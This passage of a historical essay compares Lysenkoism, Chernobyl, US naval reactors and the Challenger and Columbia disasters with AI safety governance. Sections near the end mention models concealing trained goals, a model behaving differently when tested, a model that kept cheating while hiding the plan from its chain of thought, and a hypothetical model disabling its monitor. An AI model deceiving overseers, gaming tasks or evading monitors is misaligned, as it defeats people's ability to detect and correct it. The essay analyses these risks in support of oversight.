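Stalin received reports of Lysenko's failures, and in 1952 he let a botanical journal criticise Lysenko. But Stalin died in March 1953, and Lysenko won over Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, with new promises of higher yields. In 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter to the party leadership demanding an end to Lysenko's domination of biology. They included leaders of the nuclear and space programmes, whom the party could hardly treat as saboteurs. Lysenko lost the academy's presidency, and physics institutes opened laboratories where geneticists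 could work. But he remained Khrushchev's adviser and briefly regained the presidency in 1961.

Genetics fully returned to teaching only after October 1964, when the Central Committee removed Khrushchev, mostly for reasons unrelated to biology. In 1965 an Academy of Sciences commission examined the records of Lysenko's experimental farm and found that they did not support his claims. Anyone with access to the records could have checked them years earlier. The specialists who asked for proper trials in 1929 had waited about 35 years. But the man who had chaired the 1948 session ran the agricultural academy until 1978.

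The harm to biology is clear, but the harm to agriculture is harder to measure. Lysenko did not cause the famine of 1932–33, since vernalization had barely begun to spread. The biologists Richard Levins and Richard Lewontin argued in "The Problem of Lysenkoism" (1976) that he caused no obvious loss in Soviet yields, whereas Soyfer considers the damage severe. The harm is uncertain partly because nobody knows how many farms were growing varieties that breeders like Luk'ianenko had produced by the banned methods.

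### Why physics escaped

In late 1948 Sergei Vavilov and the minister of higher education proposed a national conference to combat "idealism" in physics. Party philosophers used the word for theories that seemed to deny that matter exists independently of the mind, and some applied it to relativity and quantum mechanics. An organising committee met about forty times, planned for 600 participants and drafted a resolution that condemned leading physicists by name, including Lev Landau and Pyotr Kapitza. The conference was due to open on 21 March 1949 but never took place.

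According to the usual story, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the atomic bomb project, warned his political supervisor, Lavrenty Beria, that the bomb depended on both theories. Beria told Stalin, who called the conference off and supposedly said, "Leave them in peace. We can always shoot them later." *Stalin, the big bang and quantum physics* (Pescali, 2017) gives a version in which Stalin cancelled the conference five days before it was due to open.

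Kojevnikov found no document that supports this story. On 2 April, after the planned opening, the minister was still asking for a new date in May. On 9 April the Central Committee's Secretariat accepted a note saying that the conference was badly prepared and should be postponed, with no date given, and nobody ever set one. Kojevnikov suspects that Sergei Vavilov quietly arranged this. Vavilov was apparently at the Secretariat's session on other business. While there he proposed the organising committee's chairman for full membership of the Academy, possibly as part of a deal. According to Baxter, Pollock found no explicit reason in the records either, though Baxter thinks the bomb is the obvious one. Pechenkin (2025), in *Ideological pressure on science in the Soviet Union*, also says that nobody has documented why the conference was cancelled.

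Missing papers are weak evidence on their own, since Stalin and Beria could have settled the matter in conversation. The minister's letter is stronger evidence. If Stalin had cancelled the conference in mid-March, it would be odd for a minister to propose a new date two weeks later.

Kojevnikov also doubts that the conference would have banned any theory. The main conflict was between professors at Moscow University and members of the Academy of Sciences, whom the professors accused of monopolising journals and resources. The draft resolution would have changed who ran physics without restricting the equations physicists could use.

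The bomb may still have protected physicists in less dramatic ways. Vizgin (1999) argues in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* that physicists used the bomb effectively against ideological pressure throughout the 1940s and 1950s. Kojevnikov himself notes that critics on the organising committee spared people working on the bomb, although Landau, whose group did calculations for it, seems to be an exception. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway concludes that the bomb "saved a small island of intellectual autonomy".

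Other Soviet fields fit badly with the idea that rulers protect whatever science their survival depends on. Linguistics had no comparable military use, yet in 1950 Stalin personally rejected Nikolai Marr's anti-Western theory and restored conventional comparative linguistics. Chemists came under attack for using the theory of resonance, a way of describing chemical bonds, but Pechenkin finds that the campaign did not considerably damage chemical research. Stalin banned genetics even though it mattered to a country that had just been through a famine.

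A likelier explanation is that a field needs to be useful in a way that the ruler can check without trusting its scientists. Stalin turned a small nuclear project into a crash programme only after Hiroshima had shown that such a bomb worked. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the programme involved over 600,000 people by 1951. A successful explosion would show that the physics behind the bomb was sound, whereas Lysenko could always blame somebody else when a harvest failed.

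A ruler also has to know in advance which science he will need. The Nazi government began driving out Jewish physicists in 1933, more than five years before anyone discovered nuclear fission. In 1940 two refugees in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out that a bomb required only kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Holloway says that Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's nuclear project, was still unclear about how much uranium a bomb required when he heard about Hiroshima.

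Protection can also be narrow. According to Pescali, Soviet cosmologists had to avoid the Big Bang theory for about a decade, as it was not needed to build the bomb. The geneticist Nikolai Timofeeff-Ressovsky studied the biological effects of radiation at a closed laboratory in the Urals, because the nuclear programme wanted the results, while the state suppressed genetics everywhere else.

### An official doctrine about AI safety

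An AI equivalent might begin with a government, or a company that controls frontier AI, declaring its systems aligned. It would fund research that assumed this, block papers that contradicted it, and deny dissenters the models and computing power they needed to test the claim.

Withholding models could suppress research more effectively than anything Lysenko did. A breeder could cross wheat plants and call it Lysenko's method, but a researcher can't secretly study a model that exists only on the controller's servers. Deleting old models, like destroying the mutant strains, would prevent anyone from repeating the experiments that used them. Quiet disobedience would also be risky. If engineers controlled a model with precautions that the controller officially considered unnecessary, its good behaviour would seem to support the official account, and a new manager might remove the precautions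 to save money.

The US and British governments changed their priorities in 2025 and 2026, but neither imposed a doctrine of this kind. Axios (2025) reported that Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". The staff of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluated AI models, had not received invitations. The same month, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that recently hired staff at the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), expected to be fired, which would have removed most of the institute's staff. But these cuts targeted new employees across the federal government, so they are poor evidence of hostility to safety research in particular.

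Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would stop working on bias and disinformation (Fortune, 2025). The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year (FedScoop). At the end of May 2026, a NIST consortium also dropped "safety" from its name. Its goals now include promoting AI adoption, although its six task groups will still work on measuring and evaluating AI (The National, 2026). A new name is weak evidence of what research gets done. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, for example, called for federal investment in understanding and controlling AI systems, which covers a good deal of misalignment research.

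Elected governments are entitled to change what they fund, and researchers who lose a grant can look for other funders. A government telling outside scientists what language to use or which conclusions to avoid is more worrying. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with the institute's outside partners and had asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". This put pressure on the content of research, though a partner could refuse and continue its work elsewhere.

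Companies can apply pressure more directly, because they employ the researchers and own the models. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and grown reluctant to publish research that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors'. In December, Wired reported that researchers had left OpenAI's economics team because they thought the company was reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. Both reports relied partly on anonymous sources, and the second was not about safety. It is normal for a company to delay a paper to protect a trade secret, but withholding one because it makes the company's own model look unsafe hides a possible fault. While several developers compete, a researcher who leaves one can continue similar work at another, but if there were only one developer at the frontier, its internal publication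 rules could have much the same effect as a national ban.

On Roll-Hansen's account, Soviet pressure on biology began with a fairly ordinary demand for practical results. Many governments make that demand of scientists, but very few go on to ban a science. The Soviet demand became so dangerous because the state was the only employer and could arrest people who objected.

### Genetics or bomb physics?

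Misalignment research is partly like Soviet genetics and partly like Soviet physics. A controller would probably protect research on the AI's obvious faults, which quickly cost him money, even if he disliked the researchers, much as Stalin protected physicists because he needed them to build the bomb.

Research on hidden goals looks more like genetics. Its experiments are faster than breeding wheat, since a laboratory can train a model to conceal a goal and repeat the result within days. But because the laboratory planted the goal, a controller who dislikes the finding can call it artificial and point to millions of satisfied users.

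A leader who controls AI may have a stronger personal interest in learning whether it has a hidden goal than Stalin had in learning the truth about wheat. The Soviet cases suggest that this interest isn't enough to correct a mistake unless the leader also sees a result he can't explain away. If a very capable system has a hidden goal, the first such result might be the system acting on that goal.

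## Chernobyl and the US Navy: two ways of running secret reactors

The Soviet Union suppressed genetics, but it did not ban the physics that explained what was wrong with the reactors at Chernobyl. Specialists at the country's leading nuclear institute described the fault in writing more than two years before the 1986 accident, but the designers did not fix it. The US Navy's reactor programme was also secret, hierarchical and centrally controlled, and it has had no publicly known accident that damaged a reactor's fuel. So secrecy and central control are apparently not enough on their own to stop people from correcting errors.

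### A shutdown button that could raise power

The Chernobyl plant, in Soviet Ukraine, used RBMK reactors. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which split more atoms. In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium, while water carries the heat away and absorbs some neutrons. If the water boils, the steam absorbs fewer neutrons, so the chain reaction can speed up and boil more water.

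Operators slowed the reaction by lowering control rods that absorb neutrons. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers usually called INSAG-7, explains what was wrong with these rods. A length of graphite hung below each one to keep water out of the channel when the rod was up. When a rod was fully out, its graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre-tall core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below.

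As the rod came down, the absorbing part entered the top of the core while the graphite pushed water out of the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so power in the lower part of the core could rise until the absorber arrived. The rods moved at about 0.4 metres per second, so the graphite took about three seconds to push out the water, and full insertion took 18 seconds. The danger was greatest when nearly all the rods were fully out, because an emergency shutdown then had this effect in nearly every channel at once.

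### Who knew about the rods

Engineers measured the effect in November and December 1983, while starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania. They also saw it during the startup of Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the science behind the RBMK, warned in a letter that the effect was extremely dangerous and that closer study would probably reveal other dangerous situations. Specialists proposed redesigning the rods and, in the meantime, limiting the number that operators could fully withdraw.

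In February 1984 the design institute told every plant with an RBMK that it intended to impose such a limit, which would have been 150 of the 211 rods in Unit 4. It never did, and nobody changed the operating procedures or explained the danger to the operators. INSAG-7 says that many people thought the conditions needed for the danger would never arise, and that "apparently the matter was forgotten".

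A Soviet commission, whose 1991 report the IAEA reprinted with INSAG-7, found older reasons for the silence. The official safety report on the Chernobyl design listed none of its several breaches of Soviet safety rules, so nobody had to write precautions against them. Until 1984, the regulator belonged to the ministry responsible for the design, while a different ministry ran the plants. After an accident at an RBMK near Leningrad in 1975, the authorities blamed a badly made fuel channel and did not tell the operators of other RBMKs about the design problems behind it. Explaining the limit on withdrawn rods would have meant admitting that the emergency system broke the rules, which was probably another reason to say little.

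The operators had a rule that the core must always contain the equivalent of at least 15 inserted control rods. They thought it was meant to keep power evenly spread, and nobody had told them that breaking it could make the shutdown button dangerous.

On 25 and 26 April 1986, the operators at Chernobyl were testing whether a turbine still spinning after a power cut could run the cooling pumps. The test required at least 700 megawatts of heat. After about 11 hours at half power, the output fell to 30 megawatts, and the operators could only raise it to 200. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core, and they had withdrawn nearly all the control rods to compensate. The rod margin measures how much of the control rods' absorbing capacity is still in the core. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the controls and took 10 to 15 minutes per reading,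 so the operator probably didn't know how low the margin was.

The operators went ahead with the test at 200 megawatts. At 01:23:40 one of them pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later, according to a timeline in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, alarms signalled that power was rising dangerously fast. The surge destroyed the reactor. Two workers died that night, and 28 people died of radiation sickness within months. Estimates of later cancer deaths range from about 4,000 to tens of thousands.

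INSAG-7 leaves open what started the surge. The pumps were slowing down, which let more water boil, and this may have been enough to start it. The report calls the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" and adds that it hardly matters whether they were the last step, since people had known for years that they could be.

### How the operators got the blame

In August 1986 the chemist Valery Legasov presented the Soviet account of the Chernobyl accident to an IAEA meeting in Vienna. It blamed an extremely improbable combination of rule-breaking by the operators. The Soviet government's commission had received reports of design faults by early June, but the papers for Vienna left them out. The IAEA's advisers found the account plausible, did not look for alternatives, and repeated much of it in their first report, INSAG-1. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear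 spokesmen also endorsed the emphasis on human error, as they were trying to reassure their own publics that such an accident could not happen at home. Outside experts were therefore relying on one source, and some of them had a reason to welcome its account.

But the Soviet delegation had also brought data. Some foreign analysts put the figures into their own models and could not reproduce the surge, so they looked for an additional cause and found it in the control rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at another Vienna conference in 1987. The designers had known about it since 1983, and people who had never seen the reactor had worked it out in about a year.

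INSAG-7 withdrew several charges against the operators. No rule had forbidden running below 700 megawatts. The chief engineer had authorised them to disconnect the emergency cooling, and procedures allowed them to block an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines. The report still criticised the operators for running with too few rods inserted and for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was not in the planned condition. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and went to prison for the accident, thought that even INSAG-7 repeated false claims about how the cooling water behaved. He wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that he had told the IAEA in 1987 that these claims were false. He was not a neutral witness, but he had been right that the operators' actions did not fully explain the accident.

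The repairs were quick by comparison. Less than six and a half weeks after the explosion, the authorities announced the main measures, which included extra absorbers in every RBMK and a higher minimum number of inserted control rods. They later replaced the rods. The engineers had known what to do before the accident, but nobody could make the designers do it.

### The Navy's record

Admiral Hyman Rickover set up the US Navy's reactor office, Naval Reactors, in 1948, according to congressional testimony by Admiral Frank Bowman, one of his successors, republished by SpaceRef. Rickover ran it until 1982. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) reports 97 operating reactors and more than 7,600 reactor-years of experience as of December 2024 (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). These are the programme's own figures, and much of the evidence about its ships is classified.

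Outsiders have checked part of the record. Congress's audit office, GAO (1991), examined the programme's laboratories and its nine land-based training reactors, but not its ships. The training reactors had run for 247 reactor-years. GAO read over 1,700 of more than 12,000 incident reports and found no accident that had damaged fuel.

Even a perfect record of this length is limited evidence of safety. If the true rate were one serious accident every 2,500 reactor-years, the programme would still have about a 5% chance of reaching 7,600 reactor-years without one. A record of no reactor accidents also omits other failures. In 2008 the Navy disclosed that the submarine USS Houston had been leaking tiny amounts of radioactive water, possibly for two years. In 2007 inspectors found that sailors on USS Hampton had skipped checks on the reactor's water and forged the records. The forgery shows that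 the programme's internal reports can be false, although its inspectors caught this one.

### How Naval Reactors found faults

Rickover's representatives at shipyards and contractors wrote directly to him, so the managers they watched could not soften their reports. He also read carbon copies of his staff's correspondence every day. This way, he learned some of what each layer of management would otherwise have left out.

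The programme also required people to report trivial faults. The incident reports GAO read included blown fuses, loose wires and a worker who had forgotten his pocket radiation meter. The training reactors averaged nearly one report each per week, and each report stayed open until the contractor fixed the problem. In one month of 1989, the Idaho site recorded 199 small failures in radiation controls and listed all of them as corrected. By contrast, the Soviet designers' letter of 1984 could lapse because nobody had the job of keeping it open.

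Fleet commanders decide where a nuclear ship goes, but Naval Reactors controls the reactor's design and operating limits, so an officer with a schedule to meet cannot relax those limits. The separation is incomplete because Naval Reactors both develops the reactors and judges their safety. Its directors now serve eight-year terms, much longer than most Navy postings, so they are likely to still be in charge when the consequences of a shortcut appear.

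The law exempts the programme from review by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors. Naval Reactors asked for reviews anyway, and modified one training reactor after the NRC objected to how much radiation it might release in an accident. From January 1988 to August 1990, a Naval Reactors laboratory also checked 360 NRC documents on problems with commercial equipment and found 30 that applied to the programme's own reactors.

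Congress funded the Navy's reactor programme, heard Rickover testify year after year and could order an investigation. The 1991 audit followed allegations of unsafe conditions at one laboratory. GAO wrote to more than 4,000 employees there, inviting them to come forward outside working hours. It found no basis for the allegations, although asbestos exposure at one site had exceeded federal limits in 1986. Some documents were wrongly classified, but the auditors saw no pattern of using secrecy to hide problems.

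Congress was not entirely detached from Rickover when it oversaw his work. His supporters there helped save his career after the Navy twice passed him over for promotion, and he used those connections to stay in office far beyond the usual retirement age.

### USS Thresher and the Soviet submarines

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The sinking is not considered a reactor accident. *45th Anniversary Of The Loss Of USS Thresher* (Eccles, 2008) gives the official conclusion that a seawater pipe probably failed and flooded the engine room. The reactor probably also shut down, leaving the crew without the power to drive the boat to the surface. The shipyard had tested some of the pipe joints and found about one in seven below standard, but not all the rest were checked before Thresher went to sea.

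The U.S. Navy immediately restricted how deep all its submarines could dive. On 20 December 1963 it created SUBSAFE, a set of rules for keeping water out of the hull and for recovering if it gets in (Eccles 2013, *Submarine Safety in the U. S. Navy*). The rules require recorded evidence, such as a test result, that each critical part meets its specification. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson explains in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that SUBSAFE also divides authority, so that the manager responsible for cost and schedule can choose only among options that independent engineers have accepted. Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that his post was the authority for SUBSAFE's technical requirements (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*).

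The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification. Better technology must explain some of this improvement.

The Soviet navy is a closer comparison to the US Navy than Chernobyl is, because it also ran secret reactors in submarines and its officers also had strong reasons to want them to work. In 1961 a cooling failure on the submarine K-19 exposed its crew to radiation, and eight men died within weeks. Nine died after a reactor accident on K-27 in 1968. In August 1985, eight months before Chernobyl, workers refuelling K-431 near Vladivostok accidentally lifted its control rods with the reactor lid. The reactor exploded and killed ten people.

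The Soviet government kept these accidents secret. In 1990 representatives of the Kurchatov Institute said that designers had learned from "many years of accident free operation of military reactors in the USSR" to rely on written instructions. Some senior people there must have known this record was false, since the institute also worked on naval reactors. But civilian engineers who believed it were drawing the wrong lesson.

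### What made the difference

Money and engineering explain part of the contrast. American naval reactors are small and built to survive combat. Soviet planners chose the RBMK for Chernobyl in 1969 mainly because the equipment was easier to get, even though it had scored worst on engineering and cost among the three designs they considered. The Soviet navy also built its first nuclear submarines in a great hurry.

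The organisations also handled reports differently. At Naval Reactors, somebody had to answer a report, and operators learned the reasons for the reactor's limits. A shift supervisor at a training reactor needed at least five years of preparation. Soviet designers could acknowledge a fault and do nothing, and operators could not demand an answer to a letter when they had never learned why it mattered.

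Institutions that Rickover did not control backed the American rules. Congress could cut his budget, and foreign governments could bar nuclear ships from their ports. The president could retire him, as Ronald Reagan did in 1982, when Rickover was 82. Rickover was exacting about reactors but not trustworthy about everything. In 1985 the Navy secretary censured him for accepting about $67,000 in gifts from a submarine builder.

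An unchecked ruler might keep the fault reports and inspections, since he would want the information. He would have less reason to keep an auditor who invites his staff to complain, or a legislature that can dismiss his favourite engineer. Without those outside checks, the internal reports would depend on his tolerance for bad news, and officials who doubted that tolerance would start leaving problems out. A careful ruler could still run reactors well for decades, but nobody could stop a careless successor from dropping the rules.

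Warnings go unheeded in open systems too. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was at low power and survived. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, wrote memos urging the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but the company did not act on the memos. An NRC inspector, James Creswell, spent months trying to interest his superiors in problems at the plant and finally took them to two of the agency's commissioners on 22 March 1979. Six days later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half the core melted, although little radiation escaped.

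The American warning went unheeded for 18 months and the Soviet one for nearly two and a half years. The two countries differed much more in how long they took to report what had gone wrong after the accidents. A presidential commission took testimony about the ignored memos and published its findings within seven months of Three Mile Island. The Soviet commission's critical report on Chernobyl took five years.

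### One careful AI project

The Navy's record supports the argument for giving frontier AI to a single organisation. Suppose a developer needs twelve months to test a new system properly, but a rival is three months behind. If the developer tests for more than three months, the rival may release first, perhaps with less testing. Without the rival, the developer can take all twelve. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this kind of race in "Racing to the Precipice" (2013), where each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions. In their model, adding teams tends to make a disaster more likely, and giving teams better information about each other's progress can too.

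A single project could also put scarce safety specialists in one place, guard one set of models against theft, and collect every incident report. When it found a fault, it could fix it everywhere at once. Central control let the Navy restrict its whole fleet after Thresher and let the Soviet authorities modify every RBMK after Chernobyl.

But the RBMK's designers had no competitor who would have gained from a delay, and they still didn't fix the rods. The pressure came from production targets, and the Soviet commission found that bonuses and penalties encouraged plant staff to put output before safety. Rickover's programme was in an arms race with the Soviet navy, yet it took more care. A sole AI developer might likewise hurry because of a war, a promise to investors or an impatient leader. It could choose to spend twelve months on testing, but nobody could force it to.

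A supporter of centralisation can answer that a legislature should create the project by law and give it something like SUBSAFE, with outside inspectors and engineers who can block a release. That might well be safer than several companies racing, but power would not be concentrated in the sense used here, because other institutions could still check the project. Its safety would depend on whether they kept that ability. Control of naval reactors gave Rickover influence in Washington but no means of overpowering Congress. The head of a project with far more capable AI than anyone else might be able to use it to manipulate or monitor the project's overseers.

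The Navy's methods would also be harder to apply to AI. Its engineers learned from many similar reactors over decades, whereas AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a good record with one model may be weak evidence that the next is safe. The RBMK fault appeared whenever engineers measured the rods under the right conditions, but an AI model might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

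AI safety measures can also worsen the problem they are meant to fix. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported an experiment in which they penalised a model for revealing in its chain of thought (its written intermediate reasoning) that it planned to cheat on a task. The model often went on cheating but stopped writing the plan down. A developer that relied on this penalty could wrongly conclude that the model had stopped cheating. The researchers published the result, so other developers could learn to avoid the mistake. A sole developer that kept such a result secret would have to make sure its own engineers heard about it, which the RBMK's designers failed to do for the operators at Chernobyl.

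## Challenger, the Boeing 737 MAX and Theranos: warnings that stopped inside the organization

Specialists wrote down what was wrong with Chernobyl's control rods, but in many organisations people who notice a fault never mention it. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, used that term for when employees widely withhold information about potential problems. They argued that staff come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous, useless or both. Employees can learn this belief from each other, even in a company that has never punished anyone for speaking up.

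In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees who were studying part-time for a business degree. Thirty-four had at least once kept quiet to their bosses about something they thought important. The most common fear, mentioned by 30%, was getting a label such as "troublemaker". Others worried about damaging relationships they needed for their work (27.5%), thought speaking up would change nothing (25%), or feared punishment such as losing a promotion (22.5%). A law against retaliation would therefore address only some of these reasons. Twenty-six of the 34 believed colleagues were keeping quiet about the same problem, so a manager may hear nothing about a fault the whole team knows about.

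The interviewees were volunteers who knew the topic in advance, so the 85% may not apply to employees in general. But in a larger *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, cited in NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, only 29% of the first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. NYU Stern also summarised later research consisting of a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of which covered healthcare workers. People who felt powerless were more likely to stay silent, but the effect was much weaker if they thought their supervisor was open to hearing from them.

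None of these studies measures how many dangerous faults stay hidden. At Morton Thiokol, Boeing and Theranos, some employees spoke up, and investigators later obtained documents that show what happened to their warnings.

### The rings in Challenger's boosters

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. It had two solid-fuel boosters, each built from steel segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each joint. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) concluded that the seals in one joint of the right booster had failed.

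The Rogers Commission traced the history of the fault back to a test in 1977. Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected the pressure inside to press each joint closed, but in the test the pressure bent the joint open. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called the design unacceptable and recommended changing it, but NASA and Thiokol kept the basic design. In November 1981 hot gas burned part of an O-ring in flight for the first time. In December 1982 Marshall officially accepted that the second O-ring in each joint was not a reliable backup, so the failure of a single ring could destroy a shuttle, but flights continued.

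In June 1985 engineers inspected a booster from an April flight and found that one primary O-ring had never sealed. Hot gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, when a recent model had predicted a maximum of 0.070, and had begun to erode the backup ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", which meant that each flight needed a justification until the problem was solved. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, the senior NASA officials who had to approve launches, did not know the constraint existed.

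Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals at Thiokol, wrote two memos that July. In the first he warned that without a quick solution NASA might give the contract to a competitor, or a flight might fail. In the second he told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, that the crew could die if a joint between segments failed, and asked for a team to work on the problem full-time. Lund announced one in August. By October Boisjoly was complaining that management did not support the team, and his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on its delays with the word "HELP!"

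In December Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-standing problems. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, requested closure of the O-ring problem while he was still working on a solution. When the commission's chairman asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy later called that entry a mistake. The US Navy's reactor programme, by contrast, kept even trivial reports open until a contractor had fixed the fault.

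### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected temperatures of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Cold makes rubber stiffer, so an O-ring takes longer to move into the gap it has to seal. On the coldest previous flight, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C), more gas had leaked past them than Boisjoly had seen on a warmer flight.

That evening Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a teleconference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. The Rogers Commission later reconstructed the call from testimony. Lund recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that such a rule might prevent a launch until April. Thiokol then asked for a five-minute private discussion, which lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing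 against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then decided to recommend launching. When the call resumed, a NASA official asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to prove to NASA that its boosters were ready. That night, he said, he and his colleagues had tried to prove that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. NASA had asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, but he had no data to do it with.

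Thiokol and NASA did have better data, but nobody had analysed it properly. The managers compared only the flights with damaged rings. Damage had occurred at 53°F and at 75°F, so temperature seemed to make little difference. Adding the undamaged flights reveals the pattern. Rings suffered damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would have been

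(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.3%,

or about 1 in 300. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission chose where to divide cold flights from warm ones after seeing the damage. It is still far stronger than anything the engineers presented that night.

The warning went no higher. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy spoke to Aldrich by telephone about the ships that would recover the boosters from rough seas, but he didn't mention the O-ring question, which he considered settled at his own level. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, had argued for a delay, and according to the Online Ethics Center, he alerted the commission to the teleconference.

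### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission and asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers gave figures of around 1 in 100 and managers around 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

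Engineers disagreed about the failure rate of the main engines alone. The manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000, Marshall's engineers 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. But past flights gave little support to the managers' figure. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 launches of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought special care might reduce this rate to slightly below 1 in 100.

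NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the shuttle in 2011, and lost two shuttles. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 100, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

Feynman also attacked the reasoning behind officials' confidence. On one flight, gas had worn away a third of an O-ring's radius. Tests showed that a ring could lose a full radius before it failed, so they claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The beam was not supposed to crack at all, so the crack shows the designers misunderstood something.

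### Normalization of deviance, and Columbia

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from the design as normal because nothing terrible has followed. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that the engineers and managers were mostly following NASA's rules rather than knowingly gambling with lives. Her *System Effects* explains that a flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which suggested that a fix had worked. Once damage became common, engineers took its recurrence as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

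Vaughan also disputes that individuals hid the O-ring problem. People throughout NASA knew about the erosion, but senior officials relied on the booster project's conclusion that it was acceptable. She calls this *structural secrecy*, meaning that an organisation's structure can hide how serious a problem is even when nobody conceals it. The Rogers Commission put more weight on managers' failure to pass information up, but also found that a briefing to NASA headquarters in August 1985 was detailed enough to justify fixing the joints before the next flight. In its own inquiry, the House Committee on Science and Technology blamed years of poor technical decisions more than poor communication. Reporting the fault to more people would not have helped much if they had accepted the same analysis.

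Much of this happened again with Columbia in 2003. Insulating foam had broken off the shuttle's fuel tank on many earlier flights, and NASA came to treat it as a maintenance problem. On Columbia's last launch, a piece of foam damaged the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers turned them down, and the shuttle broke apart on its return on 1 February, killing seven people. According to the news report *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, the official investigators concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". NASA had created a new safety office after Challenger, but Vaughan notes that it lacked direct authority over safety staff at the agency's centres, and that those staff still got their funding from the activities they were checking. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history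 volume, credits Vaughan with writing most of the investigators' chapter on the parallels between the two accidents, so her agreement with them is not independent support.

A developer may normalize strange behaviour in AI models in much the same way. Suppose a model disables a monitoring program during a test and does no harm. If the developer records the incident as acceptable and the next model also disables its monitor, the second incident may seem to confirm that the behaviour is harmless. NASA could at least recover its boosters and measure the burned rubber, whereas an AI developer often can't tell how close a harmless incident came to causing harm.

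### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX in a hurry to keep up with Airbus. In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more efficient engines. In July 2011, American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy 260 Airbus jets. Boeing soon decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of developing a new aircraft.

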